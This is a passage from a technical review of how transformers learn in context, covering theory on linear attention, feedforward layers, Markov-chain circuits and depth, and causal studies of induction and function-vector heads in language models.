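For $f(g) = \sin g$, the outputs have variance $(1 - e^{-2})/2 = 0.432$. The linear component has strength $e^{-1/2}$, so $a_1^2 = e^{-1} = 0.368$. The head can therefore learn about 85% of the variance, and the remaining 0.064 stays in the error however many training prompts, training tasks or examples it gets. When Letey and colleagues simulated a similar function, $\tanh$, with a label noise variance of 0.1, the error levelled off above 0.1. Their formula gives a floor of about 0.127.

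For $f(g) = g^2$, the linear component is $\mathbb{E}[g^3] = 0$, so the head can learn nothing. The inputs $x$ and $-x$ have the same output, and their contributions to $\sum_i y_i x_i$ cancel on average. The head does best by always predicting zero, which gives an error of 3 when there is no label noise, because the outputs have variance 2 and mean 1 and the simplified head cannot output a constant. With limited training data it does worse because it fits chance patterns. If the number of training prompts is twice the square of the input dimension, the error doubles to 6. These results hold in a limit of large dimension, and part of the derivation is heuristic.

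More layers of linear attention don't solve the problem. Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025), in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, proved that a linear-attention transformer of any depth can't have a lower error than the best linear predictor. In their setup the examples do not attend to the query. Each layer therefore multiplies the query's vector by a matrix that depends only on the examples, so the prediction is still a linear function of the query, plus a constant, after any number of layers. For the square, the best such function is the constant 1, which leaves an error of 2.

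This proof does not apply to softmax attention, because softmax weights depend nonlinearly on the query. The result therefore establishes a limit only for linear attention, the variant used in most of the exact theory.

### Feedforward layers as feature builders

A feedforward layer can repair the problem by computing nonlinear features of each input before attention combines the examples. Sun and colleagues studied a simple kind, a bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear transformations of the input entry by entry. (Many current language models use a close relative, the gated linear unit.) For an input with two entries, such a layer can produce

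$$\phi(x) = (1,\; x_1,\; x_2,\; x_1^2 - 1,\; x_1 x_2,\; x_2^2 - 1).$$

Every quadratic function of $x$ is a linear function of these six numbers. Linear attention can then take its usual gradient step with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$:

$$\hat y = \frac1n \sum_i y_i\; \phi(x_i)^\top \Gamma\, \phi(x).$$

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (−1, 2), which fit the rule $y = 2x^2$. A linear head sums the products $xy$, gets $2 \times 1 + 2 \times (-1) = 0$, and predicts zero for every query. If the head receives $x^2$ as its input instead of $x$, the sum is $2 + 2 = 4$, and with a step size of 1/2 the head predicts $2x^2$.

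A single block of this kind must be wide enough to represent all the features. A quadratic function of $d$ variables has $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ features, which is 15 for four variables and 231 for 20. Sun and colleagues studied tasks whose coefficients are independent with variance 1, and proved that each missing feature then adds at least 1 to the error, whatever feedforward layer the block uses. With four variables and a width of 12, a single block has an error of at least 3.

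A stack of blocks can get around this limit. Each block computes a few of the features and updates only their coefficients, and the next block continues with others. This method is called block-coordinate descent, and for $d$ variables it needs a width of only $2d + 1$, or 9 in the four-variable case. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, with a width of 12 and 200 examples per prompt, deep stacks learned four-variable quadratic functions, and their error fell as the number of blocks grew. Six layers of linear attention without feedforward layers did far worse.

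Depth also allows more complex features, because the second feedforward layer can multiply features from the first to produce terms up to degree four. To test whether trained networks use this, Sun and colleagues trained ten-layer models on cubic functions, some with feedforward layers restricted to the original inputs. The restricted models had a much larger error, as expected if the others were building cubic terms out of quadratic ones. But the experiments compare only losses, so they don't show that the trained weights carry out block-coordinate descent in particular.

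### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

In these regression tasks, feedforward layers help a network learn a new function from the prompt. They can also store the tasks seen in training. Gibson and colleagues examined both roles in a single two-layer transformer with one attention layer and one feedforward layer in each block. They trained it on sequences of up to 256 tokens from $K$ Markov chains with ten possible tokens. They drew each chain's transition probabilities at random and then kept them fixed.

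Such a network can memorise the $K$ chains or generalise to any chain. It can also use either the frequencies of single tokens or the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. This gives four possible predictors. The generalising ones are the smoothed counts introduced earlier, in which each possible token gets one imaginary occurrence. The memorising ones work out which stored chain produced the sequence and then use that chain's transition probabilities $T_k$:

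$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{sequence}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid \text{sequence})\; T_k(\text{next} \mid \text{current}).$$

If the network uses token frequencies, the posterior $p(k \mid \text{sequence})$ is proportional to $\prod_i p_k(s_i)$, where $p_k$ gives the long-run token frequencies of chain $k$. If it uses pairs of adjacent tokens, the posterior is proportional to $p_k(s_1) \prod_{i \ge 2} T_k(s_i \mid s_{i-1})$, where $T_k$ gives the chain's transition probabilities.

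The sequence a b a a b a b b a shows the difference. Suppose training used only two chains, one that switches tokens with probability 0.8 at each step and one that switches with probability 0.2.

| Predictor | Probability that b comes next |
|---|---|
| Generalising, token frequencies | 5/11 = 0.45 |
| Generalising, pairs | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Memorising, token frequencies | 0.50 |
| Memorising, pairs | 0.80 |

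In the long run both chains produce as many a's as b's, so telling them apart requires looking at pairs of adjacent tokens rather than the frequencies of single tokens. The token changes at six of the eight steps in the sequence, which makes the first chain 256 times as probable as the second.

Memorising also needs less context than generalising. With 128 chains, the pair-based memorising predictor nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 tokens, while the pair-based generalising predictor needs around 10,000 to perform comparably.

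Park and colleagues had already observed that transformers pass through these predictors during training. Every network begins with the generalising predictor based on token frequencies, and its later course depends on the number of chains:

| Number of chains | Course of training after the first phase |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises, first from token frequencies and then gradually from pairs |
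| About 94 to 7,000 | Jumps to pair-based generalising, then slowly changes to memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | Jumps to pair-based generalising and, by extrapolation, stays there |

### The circuits behind the four predictors

To find out how the network computes each predictor, Gibson and colleagues treated the network as a graph in which every layer sends vectors to later layers. For one connection at a time, they replaced the vector it carries with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They then kept only the important connections and checked how well the reduced network worked.

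| Predictor | First attention layer | Second attention layer | Feedforward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising, token frequencies | Averages over all tokens | Not needed | The first turns the average into a prediction |
| Generalising, pairs | Reads the previous token | Attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one | Pass on and convert the information |
| Memorising, token frequencies | Averages over all tokens | Minor role | Combine the average with the current token and retrieve stored probabilities |
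| Memorising, pairs | Reads the previous token | Averages over all positions | The first encodes pairs, the second decodes the prediction |

Pair-based generalising uses the induction circuit described earlier. In the trained network, much of the information passes through the first feedforward layer, although the circuit could work without that layer.

Pair-based memorising works differently. The first attention layer brings each token together with its predecessor, and the first feedforward layer encodes the pair as a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors, and the second feedforward layer, written $\psi$ here, combines the average with the current token:

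$$\varphi = \frac1n \sum_i \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \text{prediction} = \psi(\text{current token},\, \varphi).$$

This circuit needs a feedforward layer before the average because $\lambda$ must be nonlinear. If it were linear, it would be a sum of one vector for the previous token and one for the current token. Its average would then depend only on how often each token occurs, which would not distinguish the two chains in the example. A feedforward layer can output 1 when neighboring tokens differ and 0 when they match. The average is then 6/8, which favors the first chain. As in quadratic regression, the feedforward layer builds a feature that attention alone cannot form, and attention then averages it over the prompt.

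The average $\varphi$ is a function vector, an internal summary of the task. Gibson and colleagues tested this by running the network on a sequence from one chain and replacing $\varphi$ with the vector from another chain's sequence. The network then predicted with the second chain's transition probabilities, applied to the current token of the first sequence. They also trained linear decoders on these vectors. When the number of chains was not too large for the network's width, the vectors held more information about which chain was active than vectors optimised to store pair frequencies would. The vectors therefore appear to represent something close to the posterior over chains.

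The circuit is less clear in networks trained on 64 or 128 chains. There, Gibson and colleagues had to restore many more connections before the reduced network worked well, though replacing the function vector still had the expected effect.

### The jump in an attention-only model

To explain the sudden change to pair-based generalising, Gibson and colleagues removed the feedforward layers. Because no token differs systematically from any other, they could also reduce the model to eight parameters plus a set of position weights. This attention-only model showed the same long plateau and abrupt drop in loss.

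Nearly all of the change came from two parameters. One, $\delta$, strengthens the first layer's attention to the previous token. The other, $\beta$, strengthens the second layer's attention to positions whose previous token matches the current one. On the plateau both are close to zero. The main benefit of the circuit depends on their product, but each also has a weak tendency to grow on its own:

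$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\, H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N},$$

where $N$ is the sequence length and $H_N = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1N$, which grows like $\log N$. The constants $I$ and $F_1$ depend on the distribution of chains.

The growth of $\delta$ comes from a small incidental correlation: on average over random chains, the next token is slightly more likely than usual to equal the token before the current one. With ten tokens, this gives $F_1 \approx 0.08$, enough to make some attention to the previous token worthwhile before the second layer can use it properly. When Gibson and colleagues resampled that token to remove the correlation, $\delta$ grew with the square of training time, as the theory predicts, instead of in proportion to it.

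Since $\beta$ grows faster, it sets the time until the jump, which should be proportional to $N/\log N$. Increasing $N$ from 256 to 1,024 tokens would make that time about 3.2 times as long. Simulations confirmed this relationship for simple gradient descent and for a less restricted attention model. It did not hold for networks with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing token positions that the original two-layer transformer also uses. The eight-parameter model explains why a jump occurs, but its timing formula does not apply to the full model.

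### Two thresholds with different causes

The threshold near 94 chains comes from a race between circuits. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form for any number of chains, whereas memorising takes longer when there are more. Suppose the network's prediction is roughly a mixture of two circuits' predictions,

$$\vartheta\, p_a + (1 - \vartheta)\, p_b .$$

Training increases the weight of the circuit that currently predicts better. This also reduces the gradient to the other circuit, so a small early lead can decide the outcome. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different starting weights on 94 chains, a number near the threshold. Some formed the induction circuit early, and the others did not form it within 50,000 training steps.

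Two interventions support this explanation. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of previous-token attention to a tenth of its normal rate, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the second feedforward layer the identity of the correct chain during training, the threshold rose about tenfold. Slowing the learning of attention did not change the model's architecture or capacity, so capacity cannot be what sets this threshold.

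Capacity does appear to set the second threshold. The time between the start of pair-based generalising and the return of memorising grew roughly as $(K_2 - K)^{-2}$, with $K_2 \approx 7{,}000$. By this formula, a network would take four times as long to return to memorising with 4,000 chains as with 1,000. The share of chains that the networks memorised also fell as $K$ increased, and a straight line through these results reaches zero at about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, and a network above the threshold might still memorise if trained for far longer.

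To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a small model with only the encoder, the average and the decoder. Adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed how many chains the model could usefully memorise. Removing a layer from the decoder cut the number by a factor of ten, and widening the function vector raised it roughly exponentially up to a width of about 100. The bottleneck is therefore turning the summary back into the right probabilities, which the second feedforward layer does.

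These two causes help reconcile the explanations of the task-diversity threshold in regression, which attribute it either to training time or to a limit on what a network can store. In the Markov model both explanations are correct, but they apply at thresholds that differ by a factor of about 70.

### One model under three simplifications

The study also allows a direct comparison of the three theoretical approaches, because each can describe part of the same small network.

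The Bayesian approach describes the outputs in every phase. Each predictor applies Bayes' rule with a particular prior and a particular summary of the sequence, and in the memorising phase the network's function vector carries an approximate posterior. But the pair-based memorising predictor is the best one for the training chains, however many there are. Optimality therefore cannot predict either threshold, since both depend on how fast the circuits form and how much the decoder can store.

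An attention-only transformer reproduces pair-based generalising and the jump that leads to it, but not the memorising circuit, which needs a feedforward layer to encode pairs. It also doesn't show that the induction circuit is temporary between the thresholds.

A one-layer network loses both pair-based predictors. The one-layer transformer that Gibson and colleagues trained kept its feedforward layer but went through only the phases based on token frequencies. Single-head theory captures the averaging of evidence over the prompt, which the second attention layer performs in the memorising circuit, but it leaves out the earlier layer that must first bring neighbouring tokens together.

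Transformers can generalise without induction heads. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to weight all positions equally, which makes an induction head impossible. Networks with a wide enough residual stream still reached pair-based generalising, by passing the pair frequencies through the function vector. The same predictions can therefore come from a circuit in which feedforward layers do most of the computation.

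### When early results guide later layers

In the regression theory, extra layers mostly add more steps of the same algorithm. Raj and Reddy examined a different advantage of depth, which is that the information a later layer collects can depend on the results of earlier ones.

To compare deep and shallow models fairly, they fixed a *communication budget*, the total number of values that attention may collect from the examples. A budget of $M$ allows one layer that collects $M$ values or $M$ layers that collect one value each. For regression with very long prompts, each value is a noisy measurement of the coefficient vector along some direction $u$:

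$$u \cdot (w + \xi), \qquad \xi \sim N(0, \tau^2 I).$$

A one-layer model has to fix all $M$ directions in advance, but a deep model can choose each direction after seeing the previous measurements.

Under a normal prior this freedom doesn't help, because the variance of the posterior depends on the directions but not on the measured values. In the small regression prompt used earlier, for example, the outputs 1.0 and 1.6 did not affect the posterior variance of 1/21. The best strategy is to measure the $M$ directions in which the tasks vary most, and one layer can measure them all at once. The standard test problem of in-context learning theory has a normal prior, so it is poorly suited to showing this benefit of depth.

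Raj and Reddy then constructed a prior in which earlier results do matter. Its 256 tasks are the root-to-leaf paths of a binary tree with eight levels of branching, and each of the tree's 255 branching points has its own coordinate. A task's coefficient vector is nonzero only at the branching points on its path, where the sign gives the direction of the next turn. The magnitude of these entries is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, at each successive level.

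A deep model can measure the root coordinate first, use its sign to find the next branching point on the path, and continue in the same way. A one-layer model can't find the path in advance, but it can measure the sum of all coordinates at each level, since only one of them is nonzero. This sum also includes the noise from all the others, so at level $m$, which has $2^m$ coordinates, the noise is $2^{m/2}$ times as large as for a single coordinate. With a noise level of $\tau = 0.1$, noise hides the turns beyond about 2.8 levels for the one-layer strategy and about 5.6 for the deep one. Knowing the first three turns leaves about 12% of the variance of the coefficients unexplained, and knowing the first six leaves about 1%.

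Raj and Reddy trained three kinds of linear-attention model with equal budgets: a deep one with feedforward layers, a one-layer one with feedforward layers, and a one-layer one without them. With a normal prior, all three reached about the same error. With the tree prior, the one-layer model without feedforward layers did worst, while the one-layer model with them matched the best fixed strategy that Raj and Reddy could find numerically. The deep model beat that strategy once the budget was large enough, but it did not reach the error of the simple path-following method. Longer prompts and larger feedforward layers did not close this gap, so the trained model seems to gain only part of the available advantage.

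In the deep model, feedforward layers control what attention collects. Each one uses the measurements so far to set the keys for the next layer, and the last ones turn the accumulated measurements into a prediction. Raj and Reddy tested the first role by transplanting keys in an eight-layer model. They recorded the keys from a prompt for one task and inserted them into a run on another task, from a chosen layer onwards. The error rose sharply when the two tasks' paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. It hardly changed when the tasks had nearby leaves or when only the keys in late layers were replaced. A model that always took the same measurements would have shown little effect in any of these cases.

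The main experiments used an architecture designed for the theory, in which the feedforward layers generate the keys directly. Raj and Reddy repeated the comparison of depths with ordinary linear and softmax attention. Errors were higher overall, but depth still helped with the tree prior. The key-transplant test gave similar results with ordinary linear attention. These experiments don't test whether natural tasks have enough of this branching structure to make depth useful for the same reason.

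### In-context learning without attention

In all of these accounts, attention gathers evidence from the examples. Networks without attention can gather it in other ways. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, trained ordinary feedforward networks that receive the entire prompt as one long input, whereas a feedforward layer inside a transformer processes each position separately. They also tested MLP-Mixers, which apply feedforward layers alternately across positions and across the entries of each position's vector.

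On noisy regression with eight-dimensional inputs, transformers and plain feedforward networks both came close to the error of ridge regression when they had enough training compute. Transformers did somewhat better when compute was limited. On a classification task that requires finding the label of a similar item in the prompt, feedforward networks did slightly better than transformers with limited compute and equally well with more. Feedforward networks also needed less compute than transformers on several tasks from psychology that test relations between items, such as picking the odd one out.

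Prompt length matters more without attention. On regression prompts with more than 26 examples, the plain feedforward networks failed to learn in context and did about as well as always answering zero. The Mixers stayed close to ridge regression even on long prompts, so not all networks without attention fail this way. Agarwal and colleagues had found much worse results for a feedforward network, including on regression, but they matched its parameter count to a transformer's, whereas Tong and Pehlevan compared the best configurations at equal compute. Tong and Pehlevan used only synthetic tasks, where the prompt has a fixed layout that suits a network with separate weights for each position.

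These experiments weaken any claim that in-context learning requires attention, though they don't contradict the evidence about how transformers do it. When Tong and Pehlevan trained on a limited list of regression tasks, all three kinds of network matched the memorising predictor on short lists and ridge regression on long ones. This switch with task diversity therefore cannot depend on attention, although the transformer switched at a somewhat smaller number of tasks.

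## Which mechanism large language models use

Small networks can learn in context by several mechanisms, so theory alone cannot settle which one a language model uses. Researchers have tested two proposals in some detail on pretrained models: that the model performs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, and that it relies on induction heads.

### Prompting as implicit finetuning

The gradient step in single-head theory adjusts a small linear model. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the bolder claim in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that the examples in a prompt act like an update to the language model's own attention weights. In-context learning would then be an implicit form of finetuning, which means training a finished model a little further on one task.

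Their argument starts by dropping the softmax. A head's output for a query vector $q$ then splits into a part from the query's own text and a part from the examples:

$$W_0\, q + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = (W_0 + \Delta W)\, q, \qquad \Delta W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top .$$

Here $W_0$ is the matrix the head would apply without examples, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the keys and values of the example tokens. Training a linear layer by gradient descent also adds a sum of such products to its weights, each combining an error signal with an input.

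The algebra is correct but proves little on its own. In a real gradient step, the error signal comes from the derivative of a loss. Here the value vector takes its place, and Dai and colleagues call it a "meta-gradient" only by analogy. The same rewriting works for any linear-attention head, even one with random weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' regression construction, by contrast, the values do contain the linear model's errors.

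The case therefore rests on experiments. Dai and colleagues took two GPT models and six text-classification datasets, and gave each model up to 32 examples in the prompt. Separately, they finetuned it on the same examples in the same order, with one step per example, changing only the key and value matrices. They then compared the effects of prompting and finetuning:

| Average over six datasets | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters | Baseline |
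|---|---|---|---|
| Of the cases that finetuning corrects, share that prompting also gets right | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Similarity of the changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention to the query's text | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before finetuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

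The shares in the top row are weaker evidence than they seem. With examples in its prompt, the smaller model was right in 75.5% of cases on average, so it would probably have solved most of the cases that finetuning corrects even if the two methods had nothing in common. Prompting was also much more accurate than finetuning. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after finetuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. The last two scores should be close if prompting amounted to this kind of finetuning.

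### Untrained networks and the flow of information

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output to length 1 before calculating how much it changed. Suppose the original output is $z$, and that prompting and finetuning add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each $\sqrt 3$ times as long as $z$. Both new outputs are then about twice as long as $z$. After rescaling, the two changes are proportional to $r - z$ and $r' - z$. They share the term $-z$, which gives them a similarity of

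$$\frac{\lVert z \rVert^2}{2\lVert z \rVert \cdot 2\lVert z \rVert} = \frac14 .$$

Two unrelated changes can thus score higher than either GPT model did. Without the rescaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They also ran the comparison on a transformer with random weights, which cannot learn in context. Its average similarity for attention outputs over five datasets was 0.088, against 0.086 for the trained model. Since the untrained model scored about the same, this similarity is not evidence of a learned algorithm. The result was less clear for a corrected measure that compares *changes* in attention patterns. The trained model averaged 0.22 on this measure and the untrained one 0.15, but most of the difference came from one dataset.

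In-context learning and ordinary finetuning also differ in how information flows between layers. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. In finetuning, the update to a layer depends on the error at the final output, and therefore on all the layers above it. A single forward pass cannot send that error back to earlier layers. Deutch and colleagues call this difference *layer causality*.

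They then tried a version of finetuning without this problem. It turns each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token and updates the layer using only that prediction's error. This raised the similarity for attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167 and for changes in attention patterns from 0.267 to 0.336. The scores are still low, and some of the gain might come from the new method's larger updates. Layer-by-layer gradient descent therefore remains possible, but the evidence for it is weak and correlational.

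### Different responses to order, different outputs

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that some set of weights lets a transformer run gradient descent on a given task, which the regression constructions prove. The second is that the weights from ordinary pretraining do so on any well-defined task, and proving the first hypothesis gives no support to this one.

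Shen and colleagues' main argument against the second concerns the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, whereas a language model's predictions change when the examples in its prompt are reordered. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. But Shen and colleagues had also compared prompting with two variants of gradient descent that do this. They gave LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably more under prompting than under either variant.

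Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after finetuning. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that differed only in the order of their examples. This shows that prompting and finetuning change the model's output differently, but it is weaker evidence that they use different algorithms. Shen and colleagues finetuned for up to 200 passes through the examples, whereas Dai and colleagues used one. Most pairs of models finetuned with different learning rates or training lengths also had little overlap in their lists, although gradient descent had produced both models.

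They also argue that the key and query matrices hand-built to perform a gradient step are more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's are much denser. This argument is weaker, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing what a linear-attention layer computes.

None of these tests rules out gradient descent on a small model inside the network, which is the version the regression theory supports. Shen and colleagues finetuned the value matrix of a single layer as a stand-in for such a model and again found no match, but they could not search every possible subset of weights.

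### Scoring heads for copying and for carrying a task

The original experiments on induction heads found strong causal evidence in small attention-only models and mostly correlational evidence in large ones. Yin and Steinhardt ran the causal test in larger models and compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors. Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues had earlier discovered these vectors, which are the outputs of a few heads on a prompt with examples. Adding them to the model's computation on a prompt without examples can make it perform the same task.

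The 12 models were seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. To score a head for induction, Yin and Steinhardt gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice. The score is the share of attention that the head gives, at each repeated token, to the token that followed its first occurrence. To score a head for function vectors, they shuffled the answers in a ten-example prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers and measured how far this moved the model towards the right answer.

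In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the others the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Still, in most models the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads, and the top induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Removing induction heads can therefore damage the function-vector mechanism by accident. To prevent this, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average across tasks.

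| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Similar to removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though its lead shrinks with size |
| Function-vector heads | A large drop, especially in larger models | The smaller effect in these models |

In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

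The two columns largely reconcile these results with the earlier ones. The token-loss difference, the loss score used in the original experiments, rewards copying names and phrases that recur, whereas few-shot tasks often require an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. Induction heads can therefore have a large effect on the loss score and very little on these tasks. Earlier ablations that measured few-shot accuracy had not controlled for the overlap between the two kinds of head. When Yin and Steinhardt left out this control, removing induction heads hurt accuracy in their models too.

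Yin and Steinhardt's comparison favors function-vector heads in one respect, because it selects them by their causal effect on few-shot tasks but selects induction heads by their attention to random tokens. They used different tasks for scoring and for testing, so the result is not circular, but heads that help with some few-shot tasks are likely to help with others. The experiment is convincing evidence that larger models mostly do not need literal copying heads for these tasks, but it is less informative about what the function-vector heads compute.

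Snapshots from the training of the Pythia models suggest a connection between induction heads and function-vector heads. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, but no induction head started as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. This evidence is correlational, and some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did.

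### Training models to copy more or less

If induction heads were the main source of few-shot learning, training that strengthens them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They added short sequences of random tokens to the early training text, each followed by a copy of itself, and kept total computation the same.

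In the two smaller models, the extra copying sequences made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier in the network. Scores on standard few-shot benchmarks hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text formed induction heads in earlier layers than the others and did best on the function tasks of Todd and colleagues. The copying sequences replaced some natural text, which may have lowered the other models' scores.

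In the natural-text model with 1 billion parameters, removing the strongest induction heads in each layer lowered the score on these tasks by 19.5%, while removing random heads lowered it by 4.0%. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but Sabry and Belz scored heads only for copying, so some of the heads they removed may also have carried function vectors. The measurements are also noisy. In the smallest natural-text model, removing random heads raised the score by 17%.

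*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes the opposite intervention, a training method that discourages copying by leaving selected tokens out of the loss. Two versions of the method reduced accuracy on a pure copying test by 66% and 89%, and the models also became worse at most tasks whose answers appear in the prompt. They still learned tasks that require a new answer, without the sudden drop in loss that usually accompanies the formation of induction heads. Because the experiment changes the training itself, it is causal evidence that other forms of in-context learning don't require strong copying. Some copying remained, so the experiment doesn't show that models can do without induction heads entirely.

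### An induction circuit for "add one"

The induction circuit's basic design can be useful even when there is nothing to copy. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where 7 continues the pattern. All six models they tested could do this to some extent, and their accuracy rose with more examples, even when the correct answer had not appeared earlier in the prompt.

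Ye and colleagues traced the computation in the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 by replacing signals between its components with those from a prompt about ordinary addition. The circuit they found has three groups of heads. *Previous-token heads* at each example's answer read from the equals sign just before it, where the model has already computed the ordinary sum. Ye and colleagues infer that these heads register the difference between the expected 2 and the actual 3. *Function-induction heads* at the final equals sign attend to the earlier answers and retrieve this difference. *Consolidation heads* in the last two layers then help produce the output.

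Function-induction heads retrieve an operation, whereas ordinary induction heads retrieve a token. Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function-induction heads with the same heads' outputs from an ordinary addition prompt. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

They also added the outputs of these heads and three weaker ones to the model's computation on the unrelated prompt "2=2, 3=". Together the heads shifted the prediction from 3 towards 4, but each performed only part of the operation. For an input $x$, one head raised the score of $x + 1$, another lowered the score of $x$, and another raised the scores of all digits above $x$.

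Replacing the same six heads also reduced accuracy when the model had to add two, shift the letter of a multiple-choice answer, decode a simple cipher or add in base 8. In base 8, the model seems to apply an offset without learning when it is needed. For example, 13 + 35 is 50 in base 8 but 48 in base 10, so both digits have to change. The model got only 16 of 100 such cases right.

The circuit is incomplete, and Ye and colleagues did not determine the role of the feedforward layers. The circuit also complicates the contrast between induction heads and function-vector heads, because it is wired like an induction circuit but transmits an operation. In Llama 2, the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, whereas the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified are all below layer 20. Standard scores for function vectors can therefore miss heads that matter for multi-step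 tasks.

A study of a much larger model, Llama3-70B, suggests that function-vector heads may themselves perform an abstract kind of induction. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the model sequences of arbitrary words that follow a rule, such as "lamp tree lamp, coin fish coin, road milk", where the next word should be "road". Some heads in early layers mark each word by its role in the pattern. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later heads find the word that fills it.

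Yang and colleagues tested this by transferring head outputs between prompts in which the same word had different roles. The predicted role changed as expected. Removing the highest-scoring heads of each type quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Across the model's heads, the score for predicting roles correlated only weakly with the standard induction score (0.13) but strongly with the function-vector score (0.82). The causal tests cover only two simple rules, and the correlation alone does not show that function vectors work this way in other tasks.

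### How single examples add up

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how a prompt's examples combine into its function vector $v$. They let the final position of the prompt attend only to the query and to example $i$, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each example. They then looked for weights that best satisfy

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i .$$

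The weights depended only on an example's place in the prompt, and one set had to fit a whole batch of prompts. Still, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the full function vector was at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). When Wang and colleagues inserted the reconstructed vectors into prompts without examples, the vectors reproduced most of the full vector's effect. The sum therefore approximates both the full vector's direction and its causal role well.

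This is the clearest link to single-head theory, because the coefficients after one gradient step are also a sum with one term per example. But evidence from independent examples adds up in Bayesian inference too, on a logarithmic scale, so additivity alone is not evidence for gradient descent.

The weighting of the examples differs more clearly from the theory, which weights them by their similarity to the query. Wang and colleagues tested function-vector heads on a mix of ambiguous and unambiguous examples. In a past-tense task, for instance, "cut → cut" could also mean "repeat the word", while "go → went" could not. The heads attended more to the unambiguous examples. This difference disappeared when the researchers replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with those of unambiguous ones.

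The preference for unambiguous examples was stronger when the examples could exchange information through attention. In past-tense prompts where three of the ten examples were unambiguous, those three received 32% of the attention to examples when Wang and colleagues blocked this exchange and 61% when they allowed it. The exchange improved the function vectors mainly by changing which examples the heads attended to. Its changes to the values had less consistent effects.

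They also replaced either the query or the examples to see which controls attention. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the query changed how much attention the examples received overall, while replacing the examples changed how the heads distributed that attention among them. On capitalisation tasks, however, the query had more influence on the distribution. Thus, in most of these tasks, the heads do not weight examples mainly by their similarity to the query.

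### What holds in full models

| Theoretical claim | Result in language models | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting finetunes the model's own weights | Little support | Correlational: similarity scores |
| Contributions from examples add up | Approximately true of function vectors | Causal: inserting reconstructed vectors |
| Heads weight examples by similarity to the query | Mostly false for function-vector heads on ambiguous prompts | Causal: replacing keys, queries and examples |
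| Literal induction heads drive few-shot learning | Mostly false above 1 billion parameters | Causal: ablation |
| An early head links adjacent positions and a later head retrieves the result | True in off-by-one addition, for an operation instead of a token | Causal: replacing signals between heads |
| Induction heads develop into function-vector heads | Plausible for many heads | Correlational: training snapshots |

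The causal results mostly concern tasks with short answers, and they cover attention heads far more thoroughly than feedforward layers. They also do not identify the learning algorithm, since gradient descent and Bayesian inference could both produce a function vector.

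## Whether large language models predict as Bayesians

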